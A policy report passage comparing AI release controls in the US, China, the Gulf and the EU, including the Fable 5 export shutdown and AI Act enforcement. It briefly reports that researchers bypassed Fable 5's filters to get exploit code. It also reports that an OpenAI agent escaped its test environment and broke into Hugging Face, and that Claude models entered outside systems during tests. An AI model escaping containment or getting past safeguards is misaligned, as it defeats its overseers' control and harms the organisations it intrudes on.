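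In the Gulf, the state is often both the main customer and the owner of AI companies. Abu Dhabi has budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to run its government on AI by 2027, and G42 is among the main suppliers. A G42 subsidiary and Microsoft together provide the government's cloud, which is meant to handle 11 million interactions a day between residents, companies and public bodies. Saudi Arabia's Humain also relies on orders from state bodies and state-owned companies. A ruler who dislikes a supplier's terms can replace its management instead of blacklisting it. What limits exist on this power tend to come from foreign partners such as Microsoft, whose terms of service apply to part of Abu Dhabi's system. Evidence on military use is thinnest for the Gulf, where neither the Emirati nor the Saudi government publishes its AI contracts in a form that shows what a supplier may refuse.

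## Permission before release in the United States and China

A government that decides which AI models may reach the public has power over every developer, not just those that sell to it. China has required approval for public chatbots since 2023. The United States had no comparable procedure at the start of June 2026, but by the end of that month its government had caused one company to shut down its best models worldwide and persuaded another to limit a launch.

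### A voluntary review

American officials first tested new models by agreement with their developers. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, examine their models before release. Many other leading developers later did the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. After Anthropic revealed the hacking ability of its Mythos model in April 2026, the security agencies began to want a larger role.

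On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early to strengthen critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners. Earlier drafts reportedly set the window at 90 days, and the law firm A&O Shearman sees the cut to 30 as a compromise between security officials and opponents of regulation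 within the administration.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, the review scheme gives no authority to require a licence or permit to release a model. Section 5(a) preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws. The limit on licensing therefore applied only to the new scheme, and the Commerce Department could still use its export powers against a model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the order's voluntary review could miss risks if a major developer did not take part, if officials defined covered models narrowly, or if 30 days proved too short. Storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would also create a target for hackers. The threshold for coverage is based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that tended to escape its operators' control, would not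 qualify on those grounds.

Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. These reviews had been one of the few public checks on developers' claims about their own tests.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy.

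At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for government records on AI, wrote in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

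The restriction applied to foreigners, but an online service normally cannot tell a user's nationality. A company can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but that does not distinguish a Canadian in Chicago from an American there. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans. The law firm HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic then changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data. If Anthropic builds a working nationality check, a similar order in future could leave American users unaffected.

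The government acted after researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported a way to bypass Fable 5's filters. With the filters bypassed, the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, compares this with Anthropic's account that the flaws were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models.

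Anthropic later tested eight other models on the exploit, and all eight could write the same demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If this is right, a Chinese model could give foreigners most of what the order denied them. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it. The government still had a precautionary argument, because outsiders had got past the filters within days of the launch, the underlying model was better at hacking than any rival on the market, and nobody could promise that the next bypass would be as harmless.

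On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint testing, and report serious bypasses quickly.

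The order therefore made one company more cautious, but other developers could learn little from it. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the parties settled by private letter, without a published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no proportionate remedies for a flawed model. Anthropic does not object to government power over releases as such. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amodei had called two days before the letter for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

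The shutdown also had a downside for the government, because export controls work only while foreigners want the product. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said it is never good to have only one option. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expects Chinese open models to become an attractive backup for some purposes, but says no other country is close enough in data centres or chips to make Washington reconsider.

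### Is using a model an export?

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad. It can also require one for a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. BIS sometimes tells a single company by private letter that a certain transaction now needs a licence. Such "is informed" letters have regularly blocked sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

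Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the provisions the letter cites. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a listed group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered Canadians and Britons and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

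Whether Commerce had the power to do this depends on what a user receives. The case for control is clearest for model weights, since anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But users of an online service never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers. A control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein notes that it could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

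A model's answers are a more difficult case. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that contained working attack code might therefore be an export. This theory supports requiring a licence for certain answers. To justify a ban on all access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers, which depends on the disputed facts about the bypass. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that the letter named the two models but did not name any controlled items that their answers might help to build.

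The letter went furthest in treating use of the model itself as an export. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. The government's best reply is that use allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, and the regulations still exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation with a model an export.

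In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The vote suggests that the House doubted current law covered such use, although legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. The government has a strong case for controlling model weights and an arguable case for controlling some model answers, but a weak case for controlling ordinary use, which is what the letter stopped.

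Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Such cases are hard to win because Congress, in the 2018 act, exempted export decisions from the ordinary judicial review that applies to most federal agencies. A challenger must usually argue that the department went beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution. A constitutional challenge might rest on free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme for them.

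Just Security had predicted, in writing about the June executive order, that courts would immediately frustrate a permit system that lacked plausible statutory backing. But the Fable episode shows that an order that rests on a debatable reading of a real statute and lasts 18 days can achieve its purpose before a judge rules on it.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it instead released the model to a small group of partners, which Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes as vetted by the federal government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" on social media. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing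 System*, from the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, likewise concludes that the order had created involuntary preapproval in practice.

The condition for yielding, p × L × (1 − r) > V, shows why a request may be enough. Suppose that a new model would earn $10 million a day at full launch and nothing during a limited preview. A 12-day preview, as long as OpenAI's, would cost $120 million, and an 18-day shutdown would cost $180 million. If no court could help in time, the developer should agree to the preview if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 120/180, or two thirds. If a shutdown would also drive away customers worth another $120 million, the threshold falls to 120/300, or 40%. These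 sums are invented, but before 12 June a developer would probably have put the chance well below either threshold, because it had little reason to think that a shutdown was possible.

The administration finished the framework around the start of August and briefed a handful of companies on it, but decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30 days, reviewers must keep a model in a high-security environment and log in detail who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Many developers with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the scheme.

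Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are also excluded. This avoids burdening academic researchers and small developers, but it is odd from the standpoint of risk. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model after release but cannot recall published weights, so a review of an open model could prevent harm only before release.

Secrecy may weaken the scheme even for the companies it covers. Semafor reported industry concern that firms outside the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew little about. Protect Democracy filed four requests for the text of the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies, then sued on 1 September after three weeks without receiving any records. It argued that the executive order calls for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework, and that new models were already going through the review.

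CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no published text of the framework on 10 September, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found none on 13 October. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Conner asks, among other things, whether a developer in the scheme may still share an unreleased model with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5.

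### Bills that would put review into statute

The bill closest to a licence, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, predates the June events. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and could not deploy a system otherwise. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, far heavier than the fines in California's SB 53. The bill would give the government a legal basis for blocking a release without relying on the meaning of "export", and its tests would cover loss of control as well as misuse.

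Other proposals would require testing or disclosure but not a permit. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. The Center for American Progress describes the more recent Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at the same problem. The Center itself would allow a president to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for legislation on catastrophic risks, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework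 for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

The James Madison Institute opposes a licensing requirement, arguing that any regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". It prefers that developers share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. Political misuse is a real danger, but the government found a choke point in June without any licensing law. A statute could at least specify what officials may test for, how long they may take, and when a court can overrule them. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and define a process if Washington intends to switch models on and off.

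A defined process would also have to specify what reviewers measure. An article in Tech Policy Press discusses using computing power as the trigger for review, since officials can know before training starts how much a developer plans to use. But developers can stay just under a threshold, need less computing power as their methods improve, or make a model more capable after the main training run with extra training that takes little computation. The article recommends using a computing threshold only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities.

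### How China approves a public chatbot

China's pre-release check is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice includes almost every general chatbot. A company that uses a model only for internal work does not have to file. One that builds an app on another provider's approved model usually goes through a shorter registration with the local authorities.

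In China, a developer applies to the cyberspace office of its province. It submits its own assessment of the service, information about its training data, its rules for data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials also test the model by asking it questions themselves. If they are satisfied, they send the file to the Cyberspace Administration in Beijing, which adds the approved service to a public list and gives it a filing number. By the end of March 2025 the list had 346 services.

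The tests follow a detailed standard. In February 2024 TC260 published basic security requirements for generative AI, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert state power or undermine national unity
- discrimination
- commercial wrongdoing, such as the theft of trade secrets
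- violations of other people's rights, including privacy
- answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice

A developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions across these risks. In a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The developer also keeps a list of questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample from that list. A third list contains questions that the model must not avoid, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and it may refuse at most 5% of these. A chatbot therefore cannot pass by declining to discuss politics and has to give answers that officials accept.

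The measures set no deadline for the whole procedure. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited testers in March 2023 and to the public on 31 August, as part of the first group of approved services. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model had first failed for reasons that were not very clear. The company made changes and passed on its second attempt, and the process took months. Chinese developers now release new versions every few months, so later versions evidently do not wait as long as a company's first service did.

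Refusals are harder to identify because the Cyberspace Administration publishes approvals but not rejections. None of the leading American chatbots appeared on the lists up to 2025, but their makers also exclude Chinese users. Politics can affect the procedure. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that the authorities were holding up AI features that Apple had developed with Alibaba for iPhones in China, during a trade dispute with Washington. Services that skip the filing risk removal. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, the Cyberspace Administration said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products.

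### Catastrophic risks in Chinese rules

Most of this system controls what a chatbot tells the public. Its pass marks suit that purpose, since one bad answer in ten may be tolerable when each does little harm. They would not protect against a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a single accurate answer might be enough. A test for loss of control would have to examine what a model does as an agent, such as whether it copies itself or evades monitoring, which a list of questions and answers cannot show.

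Under China's 2024 security requirements, developers are expected to pay attention to long-term risks such as models that deceive people, replicate themselves, or help to make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but the requirements include no test or pass mark for these risks. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, also covers loss of control. The framework is guidance, so the Cyberspace Administration does not have to refuse a filing from a developer that ignored it.

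In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks and lower "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. None crossed a red line, but several crossed yellow ones. No rule required companies to pass these tests before releasing a model.

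The 17 signatories of the Chinese industry alliance's commitments promised to test models before release, set up safety teams, protect their data and infrastructure, explain the limits of their systems, and support research on frontier risks. They did not adopt the Seoul text's pledge to withhold a model whose risks are intolerable. The alliance cannot punish signatories, but it works under state supervision, so regulators could fairly easily turn the commitments into filing conditions.

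According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), the government's economic planning agency said on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could apply during training, well before the present filing. But the State Council, China's cabinet, promised a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the plan for 2025.

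Moonshot took such a precaution without a known order from the state. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model is still far better at hacking.

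Moonshot chose this method because it planned to publish the weights. Anthropic can protect Fable 5 with filters that run on its own servers, and can strengthen them overnight when someone finds a bypass. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the filters, and can often remove its trained refusals with a little more training. Knowledge the model never learned is harder to add, though a user with enough attack material could teach it some. The method also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need much the same knowledge to find and repair flaws.

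### What each government could enforce

The two systems differ most in predictability. A Chinese developer knows before it starts that it must file, which office it will file with and roughly what officials will ask. An American developer faces a voluntary review under unpublished rules, and the government may respond with an export order if the developer disappoints it.

| | United States | China |
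|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive order for the voluntary review; export law for compulsion | Binding measures of 2023 |
| What brings a model in | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | A public service that could sway opinion |
| Main purpose | To stop hackers from misusing the model | To control content |
| Usual wait | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Often months for a first service |
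| Sudden intervention | Anthropic had 90 minutes | Officials can suspend a service |
| Published tests | None | Detailed for content, absent for catastrophic risks |
| Open weights | Outside the framework | No filing unless the developer also runs a public service |

The Chinese system is more predictable but not less restrictive. Its officials also have wide discretion, as the delay to Apple's features suggests, and a Chinese developer is less likely to get help from a court. Still, a standing procedure lets companies plan, and regulators can add tests to it without a crisis. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States should learn from China and European states on this point and regulate AI at home, because export controls cannot stop frontier models from spreading.

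American officials are better placed to enforce promises about cyber risk. For example, when OpenAI decides under its Preparedness Framework that a model's safeguards are sufficient, a government team with 30 days' access can check that judgement, and the threat of an export order gives the company a reason to heed the team's objections. The review would do much less to enforce promises about biological weapons or loss of control, which the classified threshold does not measure. It also does not help the public hold a company to its word while the government's framework and CAISI's findings stay secret.

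The same access could also help the government override a commitment. On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Some of the agencies that judge whether a model is safe to release therefore also want to use it, and a developer that depends on their goodwill will find it harder to refuse them. No public evidence shows that reviewers have demanded a weaker safeguard in exchange for approval, and the only known bargain, over Fable 5, produced a stricter one.

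Beijing could enforce a promise to test models before release more easily than Washington could, because it already has the offices and forms for filing, and developers are legally required to file. It could also make developers disclose more, because Article 19 of the 2023 measures requires them to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, though not to the public. Beijing cannot yet use the filing process to enforce a promise to withhold a dangerous model, because few Chinese companies have made such a promise and no official test would show that a company had broken it.

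Neither government's pre-release review covers the publication of model weights. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 12 days after releasing the model. The Chinese measures did not require a test for catastrophic misuse before the weights were published, and the American framework excludes open models from any country.

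## Inspection, fines and market withdrawal in the European Union

Unlike the American and Chinese reviews, the EU's AI Act covers models with published weights. Most of these models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but the most capable ones are not. A company can launch a model in Europe without a prior review or permit, but it must do its own safety work and show the results to the European Commission. The Commission may later inspect the model, fine the company or take the model off the European market.

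### Promises that became duties

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are capable enough that an accident or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, this duty applies once a company knows it is developing such a model, so officials should learn of the model before its release. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

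The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce its systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Neither the American review nor the Chinese filing tests cover as wide a range of risks.

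The Act states these duties only briefly and in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a framework setting out the risk levels it considers acceptable, and to proceed with a model only if the risks stay within them. This resembles the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are intolerable. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

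Signatories to the Code send the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model. They have to publish only summaries, and only where doing so helps reduce the risks. Regulators see more than they would under the Seoul text, but the public may see less. Mistral, for example, can meet its obligations under the Code without publishing the full framework it promised in Seoul.

The Code is voluntary, and companies can show compliance with the Act in other ways. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, arguing in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese or Gulf developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

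A company that refuses to sign the Code keeps all its duties and comes under closer supervision. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust and tell other companies to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

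The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the law firm WSGR. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so for the first year it could ask companies to comply but could not punish them.

### The Commission's powers, in order of use

The Commission prefers to start with talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", but it can use its formal powers if talks are not enough.

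The first of these, under Article 91 of the Act, is a request for documents and information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company then risks a fine for not answering. The Commission can also interview a company's staff, as Fortune (2026) reported. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says that refusing a request, misleading the Commission or blocking an evaluation can each bring a fine, even if the company has committed no other breach.

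The Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or if the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, warns of a systemic risk. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out what officials can do in an evaluation. They can demand access to the source code, the model weights and the hosting infrastructure, and can inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. They can also appoint outside experts, after checking for recent contracts with the company or its rivals, and the company can object to an expert who lacks independence.

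The access rules can conflict with a company's own safety commitments. The Commission may require a company to switch off logs of what evaluators do, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. Developers promise to protect their model weights partly by recording who accesses them, and an evaluation with the logs off would leave a gap in that record. The rules require outside experts to follow security protocols, but a theft through an evaluator could be as damaging as any other.

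Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but a company that ignores it can face a fine. Withdrawal would work well against a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not against an open model that users have already downloaded.

A company can also offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission has a similar power under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and used it against TikTok in 2024. It opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards within days. TikTok suspended them two days later. That August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made TikTok's promise never to bring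 the scheme back to the EU legally binding. A frontier company's voluntary pledge could become legally binding in the same way, and the Commission could reopen the case if the company broke it.

Where there is an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission does not have to follow these steps in order. The implementing act lets it bar a model from the market before opening a case, based only on a preliminary finding that the company broke the AI Act. This power is the AI Act's nearest equivalent to the American export order against Fable 5, and it is separate from the EU's general emergency laws.

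### What a fine would cost Alphabet

Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, which puts its maximum fine at about $12.1 billion. Christoph put the figure at more than €9 billion. California's SB 53 allows $1 million per violation, about one twelve-thousandth of $12.1 billion.

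The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because above that 3% of turnover is more than €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it, compared with 3% for Alphabet.

Actual fines tend to be far below the ceiling. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million, or about $1 billion, under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. That law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, about $40 billion for Alphabet, so the fine was roughly 2.5% of the maximum. The same share of the AI Act's $12.1 billion ceiling would be about $0.3 billion, which Alphabet takes in within seven hours. One case is weak evidence for a forecast, and a fine for a catastrophe would presumably be heavier. But a company should not set L at the full $12.1 billion in the condition for yielding, p × L × (1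 − r) > V. If Alphabet saw a 50% chance of a $0.3 billion fine and expected no help from the courts, its expected loss would be $0.15 billion, which it might accept for a few weeks' lead over a rival.

Exclusion from the EU market would usually cost a developer more than a fine. A hypothetical developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, 20% of it from the EU, could be fined at most $0.9 billion. A ban on its models would cost it $6 billion a year in sales, which would exceed the maximum fine after about 55 days. The developer would also avoid some costs by not making those sales, so its net loss would take longer to exceed the fine, perhaps three or four months. The comparison suggests that exclusion is the Commission's strongest threat, though the Commission has said it would use it only in extreme cases.

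### Rights of defence and the courts

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can then see the evidence in the file. If documents contain other firms' secrets, the Commission may show them only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass them on. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine.

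These safeguards go further than those Anthropic received in Washington, where the Pentagon gave it no chance to respond before the designation and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes to comply. They are weaker for urgent measures, since the Commission can impose an interim ban based on a preliminary finding before it opens a case.

A company can challenge a binding decision before the EU's General Court, normally within two months, and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The General Court can cancel, reduce or increase fines. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision. The company must ask the court's president for a suspension and show that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. Judges do not usually treat financial loss as irreparable.

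The courts therefore protect a company much better against a fine than against a ban. If a judge cancels a fine, the company gets its money back with interest, although this can take years. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the Court of Justice did not finally uphold the fine until 2024. A model that the Commission wrongly kept off the market for two years would be obsolete. In the inequality, r is high for a fine and low for a ban, so denying market access is again the stronger threat.

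### What the Commission has done so far

The first test of the EU's influence came before it had formal powers. Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco in late May 2026 to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Next Web reports that the EU had sought access for months before the company agreed in June. Agence Europe quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, as saying that companies would have to comply with such requests from August.

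Two incidents that summer were obvious cases for the new powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic said that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said that both companies had told them before going public, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The duty to report, the simplest in the Act, seems to have worked here even before the Commission could punish violations.

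Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) places the recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

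On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the two breaches themselves and on whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and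 Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

| Power | Basis | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Article 91 | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic again in October |
| Evaluation with access to the model | Article 92 | None |
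| Request to comply or reduce a risk | Article 93 | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93 | None, though a spokesman raised it in September |
| Urgent market ban | Implementing act, Article 5 | None |
| Fine | Article 101 | None |

### Speed, and the Grok case

The Commission has moved faster under the DSA, which it has enforced since 2023, than under the AI Act. Around the turn of 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, used its chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January, within weeks of the scandal. By then X had restricted the tool under pressure from several governments. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened a case under the AI Act.

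The Commission opened an earlier investigation of X in December 2023 but did not impose its first fine, €120 million, until December 2025. Christoph points out that none of the early DSA proceedings led to a fine within a year, but argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings. The first AI Act requests may have the same effect, though nobody outside the companies can yet tell.

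National authorities sometimes act faster than EU institutions. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's chatbot within days of questioning the company in January 2025, and Paris prosecutors have pursued a criminal case over X and Grok, both without needing a decision from Brussels.

Legislators also responded to the Grok images. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about ten months after the Commission opened its case. That is fast for EU law, but a frontier company may release several generations of models in that time.

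The DSA gives the European Commission a second way to regulate the most popular AI products. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so OpenAI can be fined up to 6% of its turnover if it fails to manage the service's risks. The DSA covers how people use ChatGPT but not how OpenAI trains or tests the models behind it, so it cannot settle whether the AI Act covers the summer's break-ins.

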